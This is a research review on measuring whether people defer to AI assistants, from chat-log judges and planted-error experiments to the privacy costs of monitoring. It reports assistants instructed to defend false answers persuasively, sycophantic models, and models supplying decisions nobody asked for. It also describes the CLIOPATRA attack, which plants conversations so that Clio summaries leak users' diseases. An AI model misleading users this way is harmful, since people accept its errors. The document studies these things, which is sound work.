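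These reactions are the closest the study comes to testing for unhealthy deference, since about a third of the donors, on reflection, wanted to rely less on AI in this way. But they were rejecting a general pattern, not any particular decision, and the tool called that pattern "Tell me what to think or do", which sounds less admirable than the alternative, "Help me work it out myself". The donors also couldn't have checked hundreds of labels, so their acceptance of the labels is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy.

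When asked how much they used AI, 25 donors said about the right amount and 23 said more than they would like. When asked how an AI should answer personal questions, the largest group (24) wanted an equal balance between direction and support for their own judgement. Another 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and 6 leaned towards being told what to do.

### Asking an AI and asking a person

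People might make oracle-style requests because they see AI as an authority, or because they would ask anyone the same thing. Cheng and colleagues tested this with 520 people who had a real decision to make, such as whether to take a job offer. Participants reported which way they were leaning, discussed the decision for six to eight turns and then reported their leaning again. Everyone talked to an AI, but the researchers told only 266 participants this and told the other 254 that they were talking to another participant.

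| | Told it was an AI | Told it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages that were oracle-style | 20.0% | 11.1% |
| Sent at least one | 65.4% | 51.2% |
| Sent two or more | 38.3% | 20.5% |

Participants' odds of sending at least one oracle-style request were 1.8 times as high with a declared AI as with a supposed person. Most of the difference came from decision-maker requests. The result held when the researchers excluded 68 people who had doubted that their partner was human. However, the supposed person was a model playing a human, so its replies may have differed in style from the declared AI's, and some of the effect could come from that difference rather than from participants' beliefs.

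About half of the participants asked a supposed stranger for a verdict too, so such requests are a normal part of talking through a decision. A researcher who treated each one as a warning sign would have flagged most people in both groups.

Participants in the AI group had also described AI with a metaphor before they began. Their odds of making an oracle-style request were 55% higher for each standard deviation increase in how warm the metaphor made AI seem. This correlation does not show that seeing AI as warm causes people to ask it for decisions.

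The experiment also provides rare data linking people's requests to changes in their opinions. Participants who made at least one oracle-style request shifted their leaning by 1.16 points on average, compared with 0.89 for those who made none. This could mean that people who ask for a verdict tend to adopt it, but the shift could equally come from hearing a good argument. People who were initially undecided also had more reason to ask and more room to shift.

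The two groups' average shifts were almost identical, at 1.06 and 1.03 points, but this doesn't settle whether asking caused people to shift. If it did, the AI group's average would be only about 0.04 points higher, because 14 percentage points more people asked in that group and each would have shifted by an extra 0.27 points. An experiment with 520 people could not detect a difference that small.

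### Models that take sides

An assistant's behaviour could also encourage such requests. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to one of three AIs, with which they discussed personal matters every other day for three weeks. A sycophantic AI affirmed their views, a challenging one questioned them, and a neutral one offered several perspectives without taking a side. Cheng and colleagues later applied their judge to the logs of 1,015 participants.

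Oracle-style requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic AI, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the neutral one. The difference was statistically significant but amounted to only about one extra request per hundred messages. Flattery doesn't seem to be the cause, since the challenging AI had the same effect as the sycophantic one. Both gave users conclusions more often than the neutral AI did, which may have led people to ask for more of them.

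Oracle-style requests rose significantly over the three weeks with the sycophantic AI (a correlation of 0.62, p = 0.03) but not with the neutral one (0.40, p = 0.19). This does not show that sycophancy makes people increasingly dependent, because two very similar trends can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. When the researchers compared the trends directly, they found no difference between the three groups (p = 0.99).

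The original study measured something closer to deference. Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of the sycophantic AI reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. They also came closer than the neutral group to preferring it over friends and family for personal advice, though the difference was small (0.37 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.19 standard deviations). But following a sycophantic AI's advice often means doing what one already intended, which is not deference.

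Cheng and colleagues also asked 198 people to choose between two replies to the same message, one that supplied a conclusion and one from a model retrained to avoid doing so. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude had no such comparison. People chose the less directive reply 46% of the time by default, and 53% when told to imagine that they wanted to reason through the problem themselves. By default, then, they slightly preferred being told what to think. The participants were judging replies to other people's problems, and might feel differently about their own.

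### What a request reveals

An oracle-style request doesn't show whether the person followed the answer. Someone who asks "Should I quit?" may want a second opinion to argue with, and may ask a sister and two colleagues the same thing. People can also defer without making an oracle-style request, for example by asking "What are my options?" and taking the first recommendation, because an assistant can supply a decision that nobody asked for. In tests on the public messages, GPT-5.5 gave users a conclusion more often than other models did, even when they had asked only for options or considerations.

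The wording may also be a habit. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied how WildChat users phrased their opening requests. Regular users settled on two to four ways of phrasing them within about five sessions, even though they kept bringing new kinds of task. One user began with "please" and full sentences and later typed bare instructions. If such a person types "quit or stay?", the brevity may come from months of asking for code and emails. But Zhu and colleagues also found that people phrased requests for emotional support differently from other requests, so habit probably doesn't explain everything.

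Convenience is another ordinary explanation for these requests. Of the 52 donors, 81% said they took personal questions to an AI because it was available when they needed it, and 65% because it was faster or easier than asking a person. One admitted to typing whatever came to mind. Another said they asked AI to decide things when they were under stress and went back to working things out themselves once life returned to normal. Someone reading a log of that person's messages would see a burst of oracle-style requests but couldn't tell whether the habit was a sensible way of coping.

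People's reasons are hard to recover from their messages. Participants in ThoughtTrace noted privately why they sent particular messages. Jin and colleagues had three leading models guess those reasons from the conversation, and an LLM judge scored the guesses from 1 (no overlap with the stated reason) to 5. The average score was 2.93, roughly partial overlap. An LLM can therefore recognise that a message asks for a decision but be wrong about why the person sent it. Researchers could use the participants' notes to check how many oracle-style requests came from people who wanted someone else to decide.

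Cheng and colleagues acknowledge these limits and explain why they started with requests. Most research on reliance concerns questions with a right answer, which personal questions lack, so they studied how people approach the AI instead. Chat logs record this on a large scale, while effects on people's beliefs and relationships may be subtle and slow to appear. The researchers decline to say which questions are reasonable to hand over, because they cannot determine that from a message alone. As a next step, they suggest asking people to label a sample of their own messages with what they had intended and what happened as a result.

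## Testing signs of deference against errors accepted and unaided performance

Researchers can test how well requests and other signs indicate deference without relying on people's accounts of themselves. They can plant errors in an assistant's advice and see who accepts them. They can also take the assistant away and see how well people manage alone.

### Planted errors and mouse movements

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people three tasks and an assistant they had instructed to give false information. Participants ranked 15 items by importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. For the summary and the trip, the researchers measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that ended up in the finished text.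 For the ranking, they measured how much worse people did with the assistant than without it.

A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. Software cut the recordings into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar ones. The researchers then looked at what people were doing in the groups with unusually high or low overreliance, and described five patterns:

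| Behaviour | Task | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting whole paragraphs without editing them | Trip | High |
| Reading the task carefully before starting | Summary and trip | Low |
| Returning to the assistant's answer for each item | Ranking | High |
| Scrolling quickly and moving large blocks of text, rather than editing particular words | Summary | High |
| Pausing, then writing the assistant a follow-up question | Ranking | High |

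The link between pasting and accepting errors is partly automatic. If an assistant's paragraph contains three false admission prices, anyone who pastes it unedited accepts all three errors. Careful reading at the start is a more interesting sign because it comes before the person has accepted or rejected anything.

The patterns are also not yet a working detector. The study gave each window the person's score for the whole task, so a habit could look risky because of something else the same people did later. The instructions told participants to use the assistant, and each task had a 15-minute limit, so some of the copying may have been a way to finish on time. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a predictive model.

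### People who voiced doubt and still accepted the error

The last pattern in the table matters most for language measures. Nine people in the ranking task stopped, apparently unsure about the assistant's answer, and then asked it questions such as "Why are salt tablets useful?" and "But there is no air on the moon?" They still had high overreliance. One participant reported arguing with the assistant until "it convinced me". The researchers had told the assistant to defend its false ranking, so it responded to requests for reasons with more false ones.

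Someone reading these chats would probably have taken the challenges as a sign of independent thinking. The study shows that sceptical wording is weak evidence of independence. Nine people in one task are too few to show that doubters accept more errors than others, and the study does not report how many people voiced doubt and then rejected the error.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) also found that people's opinions of an assistant could differ from how they responded to its advice. Students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI and answered those again. The researchers decided in advance which answer the AI would argue for.

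In one experiment, 128 students never learned which answers were right. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, the AI always argued against their original answer. About 40% would have switched by chance, but students switched 89% of the time when the AI had been wrong on all four earlier questions and 90% when it had always been right. Yet students with the always-wrong AI had partly noticed its errors. They rated it as making more mistakes, at 4.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.0 for the always-right AI.

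Another experiment, with 420 students, made it harder for the AI to mislead them. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI argued for the wrong answer. An AI with a record of errors still persuaded 48% of students to give up the right answer when they had received no feedback, but only 21% when they had learned the correct answer after each question.

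Some students in that experiment saw only a one-line message stating the supposedly correct answer. It persuaded 17% of them, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation with the AI. People who accept an answer without an argument are clearly deferring. Those who accept it only after a conversation may have weighed the AI's argument and found it convincing, which is closer to forming a bad judgement of their own. Accepting an error is therefore not always a sign of deference.

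### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, as opposed to deliberately handing it a task. Their three experiments involved 1,372 people and seven puzzles that each have an intuitive wrong answer. Participants could consult ChatGPT on each puzzle, and hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the intuitive wrong one.

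In the first experiment, people with access to the AI consulted it on slightly over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong ones 80% of the time. People without access solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the AI's answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

The figure of 80% overstates how often the AI led people astray, because many would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all the puzzles where the AI was set to be wrong, but people consulted it on only 52.8% of those. If access made no difference when they did not consult it, the effect where they did was:

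14.3 / 52.8 ≈ 27%

So the AI caused people to give a wrong answer in only about a quarter of the cases where they consulted it and it was wrong. People who would have made the same mistake alone may still have deferred, but we can't tell from their wrong answers. Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by recording people's answers before giving them the advice.

How readily people deferred also depended on the situation. In the third experiment, participants rejected wrong advice 20% of the time under ordinary conditions. Those who earned money for right answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right rejected it 42% of the time. A sign of deference that works when little is at stake might work differently when people have a reason to be careful.

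### The disappearance of "I don't know"

People can also respond to a hard question by declining to answer it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and chose an AI model that nearly always got them wrong. The table shows how often people declined to answer, mostly by writing "I don't know" or leaving the answer blank:

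| Experiment | People | Money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | 812 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | 853 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In the first four experiments, people chose whether to consult the AI. In experiment 4, its answer appeared automatically, and the result was much the same. Where money was at stake, people gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, so a guess less than 50% likely to be right would lose money on average. People still declined to answer far less often when they had access to the AI.

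Without money at stake, people with access to the AI gave right answers 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Some of those with access must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the tool was unreliable. But someone who had never noticed the turtle's colour could not tell that the advice was wrong, and may have had good experiences with AI on other questions. Their habit of trusting it may still have been reasonable, even though it led to a mistake here.

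### What rising confidence does to language measures

In Experiment 2, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Access to the AI raised the average from 37.7 to 73.5 when money was at stake, and from 29.6 to 75.9 when it was not. The drop in "I don't know" answers explains little of this increase. Even if everyone who declined to answer had rated their confidence at zero, the average for actual answers without AI or money at stake would have been only about 36 (29.6 / 0.83).

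Shaw and Nave found a smaller rise, from 65% to 77%, in their first experiment. In their third, people were about as confident when the AI was set to give wrong answers as when it was set to give right ones. Still, each additional ten points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of a right answer, so if people were right half the time at a confidence of 60, they would be right about 60% of the time at 80.

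Any measure that treats hesitant language as a sign of deference has a serious problem, because people may sound more certain after adopting an AI's recommendation. Suppose someone writes to a friend in March, "I don't know what to do about my job, maybe I should stay." In April, after a week of conversations with an assistant, they write, "I'm leaving, it's definitely the right decision." The second message has no tentative words and presents the writer as the one deciding. A measure based on either feature would show the person becoming more independent, even if they had simply adopted the assistant's recommendation.

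The effect might also outlast the conversation. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed higher after the AI was no longer available. Comparing someone's messages from before and after they began using an assistant would not solve the problem, because the assistant could have changed how certain they sounded.

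These experiments measured ratings and short answers, so they don't show how people would explain a decision to a friend. Even short answers were hard to code. Marcoccia and colleagues counted a hedged guess such as "green?" as an answer. They had planned to check their own coding with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but neither model could reliably tell such guesses from refusals to answer. Researchers who want to use an LLM judge to track uncertainty should first test whether it can make this distinction.

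### Playing without the assistant

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, October 2026) used a different criterion, performance without AI. Participants solved a board-game puzzle with an AI coach and then similar puzzles without it. The coach had the best move each time and could reveal it on request, so asking for the answer was a good way to do well on the first puzzle.

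They began with Connect Four and 139 people. Those who did well alone had more often explained their thinking to the coach. They had also asked it for moves, but were more likely to add their own reasoning when they did. The researchers then tested these two behaviours in Othello, where players try to finish with the most discs on a board of 64 squares. The table shows how the share of a person's messages containing each behaviour correlated with their final number of discs:

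| Behaviour in Othello | With the coach | Without the coach |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud ("If I go there, they can block…") | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Asking for the move ("What should I do now?") | +0.38 | −0.22 |

The 111 people in the right-hand column played two puzzles alone. Thinking aloud accounted for about 13% of the variation in their results, and asking for the move accounted for about 5%. These correlations are useful for studying behaviour but far too weak to judge individuals by.

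Two players illustrate the contrast. One opened with "Where?!", then typed "now?" four times, and finished with 33 discs with the coach but averaged 24 without it. The other asked about general principles and never asked for a move. That player finished with 19 discs with the coach but averaged 36 alone, and complained that the coach wasn't helpful. A satisfaction survey would have been misleading here, as users' ratings were in the Claude study.

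The correlations do not show that asking for moves made anyone worse. Li and colleagues also tested 100 people who never had the coach. People who had often asked for moves did not do significantly worse alone than this group. Those who had thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages did better than the group by 1.8 discs, but people who think aloud may simply be more interested in the game. The researchers adjusted for confidence, self-rated skill and the quality of the first move, but these measures barely predicted performance even among people without the coach.

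Unaided performance also measures learning rather than deference itself. Someone who wants to finish an Othello puzzle and never play again loses nothing by asking for every move. Unaided performance is more relevant to unhealthy deference when people want to keep the skill, as with the programmer who told the assistant they want to improve.

### Reliance on AI companions

Questions about feelings and relationships have no right answers and no scores. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (November 2026) point out that there is therefore no obvious point at which emotional reliance becomes excessive. They instead look for signs that reliance has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. Their taxonomy lists 14 behaviours that may indicate overreliance and, separately, 35 kinds of harm.

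After removing histories that consisted only of role-play, the researchers applied it to 114 conversation histories that 110 users of the companion services Character.AI and Replika had donated. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63% of the histories, and evidence of harm appeared in 10.5%.

One of the behaviours, "emotional deference", is close to deference as defined here. It means giving the AI authority over an emotionally important judgement, such as whether one is overthinking a relationship problem. The coders found 87 examples in 13 histories.

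Three to five people coded each history. Their median agreement across the 14 behaviours was 0.73 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is fairly good for such subtle judgements. The researchers then compared language models' labels with the human ones. For emotional deference, the best model had an F1 score of 0.93. F1 combines the share of true cases a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

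That score came from test sets in which one message in five was a true case. In the full collection, emotional deference appeared in about one user message in 146. Suppose that in the test sets the model finds 93% of true cases and 93% of its flags are correct. It would then wrongly flag about 1.7% of other messages. Across all 12,726 user messages, it would make about 81 correct flags and 218 false ones, so only 27% of its flags would be correct. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the researchers deliberately chose messages with other signs of reliance for half of the negative examples, and these are easier to confuse with deference than ordinary messages are.

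The harm codes are not an independent criterion either, because the same people coded reliance and harm from the same conversations, and "dependency" was one of the most common harms. We learn little about whether dependence is harmful from finding that emotional dependence often occurs alongside dependency. Nguyen and colleagues are careful not to claim that the behaviours cause or predict harm.

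Several sessions from the same user could show whether reliance grows, but only 63 users had usable timestamps. Half of these users had two sessions or fewer, and half had histories of about two and a half hours or less. A few had much longer histories, but the data are too uneven to show how reliance usually develops.

### Words, requests and actions compared

No study has tested words, requests and actions against the same criterion, so the strengths in this table are not directly comparable:

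| Sign | Checked against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting without editing (Liu and colleagues) | Planted errors kept | Linked to more errors, partly by definition |
| Questioning the assistant (Liu and colleagues) | Worse ranking with false advice | Did not protect nine people |
| Rating the assistant as error-prone (Jones and colleagues) | Switching to its answer | Ratings differed but switching did not |
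| Confidence (Shaw and Nave) | Right answers | Weak guide to accuracy; similar after right and wrong advice |
| Asking for the move (Li and colleagues) | Unaided play | −0.22 |
| Thinking aloud (Li and colleagues) | Unaided play | +0.36 |
| Emotional deference (Nguyen and colleagues) | Human labels of the same text | Detectable, but no independent criterion |

People's actions seem to be the best guide to whether they accepted an answer. But observing those actions requires more than a chat log, and people act on many personal decisions offline.

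Requests for answers have some predictive value, though less than thinking aloud. Cheng and colleagues' experiment on real decisions also suggests this value, since people who asked for a verdict shifted their leaning somewhat more than those who did not.

People's reasoning about the problem may be a better sign of whether they are deferring than their opinions about the assistant. One Othello player repeatedly asked the coach to confirm that it was certain and had considered other outcomes. This player did very well with the coach (41 discs) and poorly without it (26). However, people who asked questions like "But there is no air on the moon?" were also reasoning about the problem, and they still accepted the false ranking. Thinking aloud probably helps more when the assistant is right and can correct a misunderstanding than when it defends an error.

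### Criteria for decisions without a right answer

None of these criteria would work for someone asking whether to leave their partner. Researchers cannot plant a wrong answer because they do not know the right one, and trying would be unethical. They also cannot wait to see which choice was right. Jones and colleagues note that some interpersonal questions are never decisively resolved, and a person who leaves will never find out how staying would have gone.

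A decision recorded before the advice is the most practical substitute. Jones and colleagues put confidence on a scale from −100 (certain of the opposite answer) to +100 (certain of the AI's answer) and halved the change. Suppose someone is 60% confident that they should stay, and after talking to an assistant that recommends leaving, they are 40% confident that they should leave. Their shift is:

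(40 − (−60)) / 2 = 50 points

This would also detect influence the person had not noticed, as when a magician steers a choice. But the same shift could come from learning something important, for example that the partner's behaviour was abusive.

Researchers could isolate the effect of an assistant's recommendation by giving everyone the same considerations and randomly varying only the recommendation at the end. For example, if 65% of people enrol in an evening course when the assistant recommends it and 45% when it recommends against it, the recommendation alone changed the decision for at least 20% of them. Researchers could then check whether the gap is wider among people who had earlier said things like "you know better than me". This would test a verbal sign directly, but it would be acceptable only for decisions where either choice is reasonably safe. The results may not apply to decisions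 such as whether to end a marriage, where people may defer less or more.

For such decisions, researchers could ask people to write down their reasons beforehand and again a month later, without the assistant. Someone who can explain why they left, and would stand by the decision if the assistant changed its recommendation, probably has their own reasons for it. If their only reason is that the assistant recommended it, they have deferred. The method can fail because people can invent reasons for choices they never made, as they did in the choice blindness experiments.

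Measuring later regret would help identify unhealthy deference. The experiments above were too short to measure it, and regret appears in Claude logs only when people return to complain. Researchers would need to contact everyone at fixed times, including those who were happy with the outcome. They should also ask separately about how people made the decision and how it turned out. A person might be glad of the result but wish they had made up their own mind, or be miserable about it and still think they decided in the right way.

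## What it costs in privacy to look for deference

The most convincing evidence that someone is starting to defer to AI would come from following their decisions for months. It would also be the most invasive to gather, because researchers would have to collect the person's most intimate conversations, keep them in order, and link them to someone they can contact.

In one of the two large chat studies, Sharma and colleagues had 1.5 million conversations, but privacy restrictions meant they could only look at each transcript separately. In the other, Cheng and colleagues followed individuals for years, but most of the people who qualified didn't complete the study. Some may have been unwilling to share their chats, but having to request a download and come back another day may also have put people off.

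### Clio: summaries instead of chats

Sharma and colleagues used Clio, Anthropic's system for studying conversations without having staff read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe four layers of protection:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short summary, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
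3. A larger model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again leaving out private details.
4. A model checks each description and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

If someone tells Claude they want to leave a named 15-person firm because their manager drinks, the summary might read "asks whether to resign over a manager's behaviour", and analysts would see only a group called something like "advice on leaving a job". A small number of authorised staff can open the original conversations.

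Tamkin and colleagues tested these layers on 5,000 conversations. An automated checker rated about 10% of the raw conversations as identifying a person or a small group. The share fell to about 1.5% for the summaries and to zero for the group descriptions. The checker seemed accurate, since it classified about 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. But nobody was trying to cause a leak in the test of the layers, so it measured only accidental ones.

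Clio's protections also depend on company policy. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops the minimum group sizes and the final check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. It could presumably search for deferential users in the same way, and cheaply. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at about $49, so analysing a heavy user's thousand conversations would have cost about 50 cents at 2024 prices.

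### An attack on the summaries

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested deliberate attempts to cause a leak. They added 100 invented medical conversations to a set of public chats and ran their own copy of Clio on them. The attacker knew the age, gender and one symptom of the patient in each invented conversation, and planted other conversations designed to make a group description reveal that patient's disease.

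When Claude models ran the system, a simple version of the attack identified the right disease for 34% of targets, compared with 22% for guessing from the known facts alone. A more cautious version, which answered only when a description revealed a disease, gave an answer for 17% of targets and was right every time.

In a further test with four families of models, the attack extracted diseases from 163 group descriptions, and Clio's final check flagged none of them. It gave more than half the best possible privacy score, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender are common information. But an attacker can still combine such details to identify someone.

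The attack works less well on large collections. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of targets exposed fell from 26% among 1,000 chats to 2% among 100,000. The risk to any one person in a study of a million conversations is probably small, but a single successful attack by an abusive former partner who knows a lot about them could still do harm.

When the researchers reported the risk, Anthropic acknowledged it and described several defences it was exploring. In August 2026 it announced a pilot that lets outside researchers use Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and reported that independent testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the testers did not consider outsiders who plant conversations.

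### The donation tool: labels without text

Cheng and colleagues' tool handled each donor's chats in four steps:

1. The donor downloaded their history from ChatGPT or Claude and opened it in the tool, which read the file in their browser.
2. The tool sent the conversations through the study's server to Google's Gemini for labelling. The server held the text in memory without saving it.
3. The donor saw charts of their own use, with examples from their own chats.
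4. The donor downloaded a file of labels, timestamps and totals, which contained no conversation text. They could inspect it before deciding whether to send it to the researchers.

The researchers never received the donors' conversations, but Google did, and it had not previously held them. The researchers told donors about this beforehand.

This design makes errors harder to find, because the researchers cannot compare a donor's labels with the messages. If they improved their definitions, they would have to ask every donor to run the tool again. The labels alone can also reveal private information, such as that someone asked forty questions about a relationship in one week, all between 2 and 4 a.m. The managers, partners and friends whom donors wrote about had no say in whether those messages were analyzed.

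### Analysis on the person's own device

A model on someone's own phone or computer could label their conversations for deference without sending them anywhere new. The person could see whether they were asking the assistant to make more decisions than a year ago, and could delete the result. The company behind the assistant would still have the original chats unless the assistant also ran on the device. A model small enough for a phone might make more mistakes than a larger one.

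| Design | Where the text goes | What researchers receive | Can it show change within a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio | Stays with the company that runs the assistant | Statistics and descriptions of groups | Not as Sharma and colleagues used it |
| Donation tool | Through the study's server to Google | A label and time for each message | Yes |
| Own device | Nowhere new | Nothing, unless the person sends results | Yes, to the person |

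Researchers would learn nothing from the third design unless people sent some data back. A device could send a single answer, such as whether the person's requests for AI to make decisions had risen, and disguise it with random noise.

### What the noise costs

Suppose 10,000 people take part. Each device tosses a virtual coin. On heads it reports the truth. On tails it tosses again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is real, but researchers can still estimate the total. If requests truly rose for 8% of people, about 29% of devices will report "yes" (half of 8%, plus 25% from the second toss). The researchers can then work backwards:

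(29% − 25%) × 2 = 8%

The margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.5 if every device had sent its true answer. To match that precision, the researchers would need about eleven times as many people. The noise would completely hide something that affects one person in a thousand.

This is a simple case of differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that published results reveal very little about any one record. For any possible result, it requires that:

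probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. δ is a tiny allowance for failure, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 1, adding a record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, which gives very little protection.

If people trust a central organisation with their true answers, it can add noise once, to the total. At ε = 1, the count of 800 people whose requests rose would typically be wrong by only about one. But the privacy guarantee covers only what the organisation publishes, and the organisation would still hold everyone's answers.

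The amount of noise needed also depends on whether a "record" is a conversation or a person. Protecting someone who contributed up to 1,000 conversations normally requires about 1,000 times as much noise as protecting a single conversation. The Claude study found 539 conversations with moderate or severe authority projection, and an average error of 1,000 would make that count meaningless. Counting people avoids the problem, because each person can change the total by at most one. A finding such as "8% of users now ask for more decisions" could therefore be private and accurate.

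Detailed descriptions lose much more to privacy protection. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a differentially private system modelled on Clio. The system describes each group of conversations using keywords from a fixed list. At the weakest privacy setting, it covered 72% of the topics that a non-private version found, but at the strongest it covered 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Small groups are the hardest to keep, which makes severe deference harder to find. An LLM judge usually preferred the private summaries to the non-private ones, so a set of summaries can read well while leaving out most of what people talk about.

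Researchers can lose less information by choosing their questions in advance. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) used this approach and correctly answered 63% of factual questions about the WildChat collection at ε = 1, compared with 6% for Urania. The comparison favours their system, which they designed for such questions. Even at ε = 10, the system could not recover long sequences of topics within a conversation. A study of how someone's requests change would probably have to reduce each history to one or two numbers before adding noise.

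Large companies can already do this kind of analysis. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images. A model answered yes-or-no questions about each conversation, and nobody read the prompts. The published statistics had a combined ε of at most 0.04, so any one conversation could make a result at most about 4% more likely. Google could use the same method to check whether users want the AI to decide for them.

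### How others could use the results

A list of people who readily do what an assistant tells them would be valuable to advertisers, political campaigns and fraudsters. The judge in the Claude study also rated users' vulnerability from the same transcripts, so one analysis could identify both who is struggling and who is likely to follow advice. People may reveal an illness without naming it, for example by asking whether they can drink alcohol while taking a particular medicine.

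A wrong label does more harm when it is attached to a person's name. When true cases are rare, most of a detector's flags can be false alarms. Researchers can correct a published average for this, but a person a company has wrongly marked as dependent may never find out. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often wrongly flagged people who wanted help with CVs and job applications, possibly because these documents contain so much personal information. People who ask an assistant about quitting their job may well ask for the same kind of help.

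Stored conversations can also be sold. The companion service Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for auction. According to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, people use the service for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), which summarises a statement from California's attorney general, reports that the sale covered over 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. The data for sale linked chats to users' profiles and included risk scores that the company had given to users it flagged, possibly to protect them.

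The 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the sale before the auction, set for 1 December. They argued that the company had promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). Nguyen and colleagues looked for emotional deference in Character.AI histories that users had chosen to donate. A new owner would be technically able to run a similar detector on millions of people who never agreed to it.

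### What the law requires

In the EU, scoring how much a person defers would count as profiling under the General Data Protection Regulation, which defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as behaviour, health or preferences. A company needs a legal basis for this, such as consent. The regulation also prohibits processing data about health, sex life, religion and political opinions unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or certain research with safeguards. A tendency to defer is not one of these restricted categories, but conversations about whether to leave a marriage will often include information that falls into one. People also have a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. These are the rules as the EU adopted them in 2016, and the European Commission proposed amendments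 in November 2025.

California relies more on letting people opt out. Its Consumer Privacy Act treats inferences about a person's "psychological trends" or behaviour as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile. People can tell a business to limit its use of sensitive information, including information about their health. This right applies only when the business handles the information to infer something about the person, which is the purpose of a deference detector.

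The act also has an exception, relevant to cases like Character.AI, under which handing personal information to a company that takes over a business in a bankruptcy does not count as selling it, provided the new owner follows the act. To use the data in ways that materially conflict with earlier promises, the new owner must notify people first. Notice protects people much less than consent, especially if they stopped using the service years ago.

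### People who know someone is watching

People may write differently once they know that a company or researcher is looking for signs of deference. After seeing their results, 6 of Cheng and colleagues' 52 donors said they planned to disclose less personal information to AI. They were reacting to their own data rather than to continuous monitoring, which might have a stronger effect.

Self-censorship also distorts the measure. Suppose someone asks an assistant 100 personal questions a year, and in 50 of them asks it to judge or decide. If they learn about the monitoring and take 20 of those 50 to a different chatbot, the share in the monitored log falls from 50% to 38% (30 of 80). The person appears more independent but defers as much as before. Others might reword their requests instead.

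Keeping the monitoring secret would avoid this problem only until someone found out, and people could not consent to monitoring they did not know about. Tamkin and colleagues recognised that users might find Clio invasive and lose trust in AI assistants, and they published how it works. Self-censorship may do the most harm to people who have nobody else to ask and stop asking at all.

### Whether to monitor

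The best argument for monitoring is that nobody will correct a harm they have not measured. Tamkin and colleagues argue that tests before release cannot anticipate everything people will do with an assistant. Clio detected networks of accounts whose individual conversations looked harmless, and deference that builds up over months could be just as hard to see in a single chat. Without a measure of deference, a company may rely on user ratings, and users gave higher ratings to conversations with disempowerment potential. Companies already store these conversations, so declining to study them does not make them private.

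Using a conversation to judge someone's character is more invasive than storing it. Once a company has a score for each user, it may sell the scores or use them for other purposes. The loss of privacy is immediate, but the benefit is uncertain because no study has shown that the signs in people's wording predict unhealthy deference. Some people want an assistant to decide certain things for them, and they may reasonably feel that this choice is none of the company's business.

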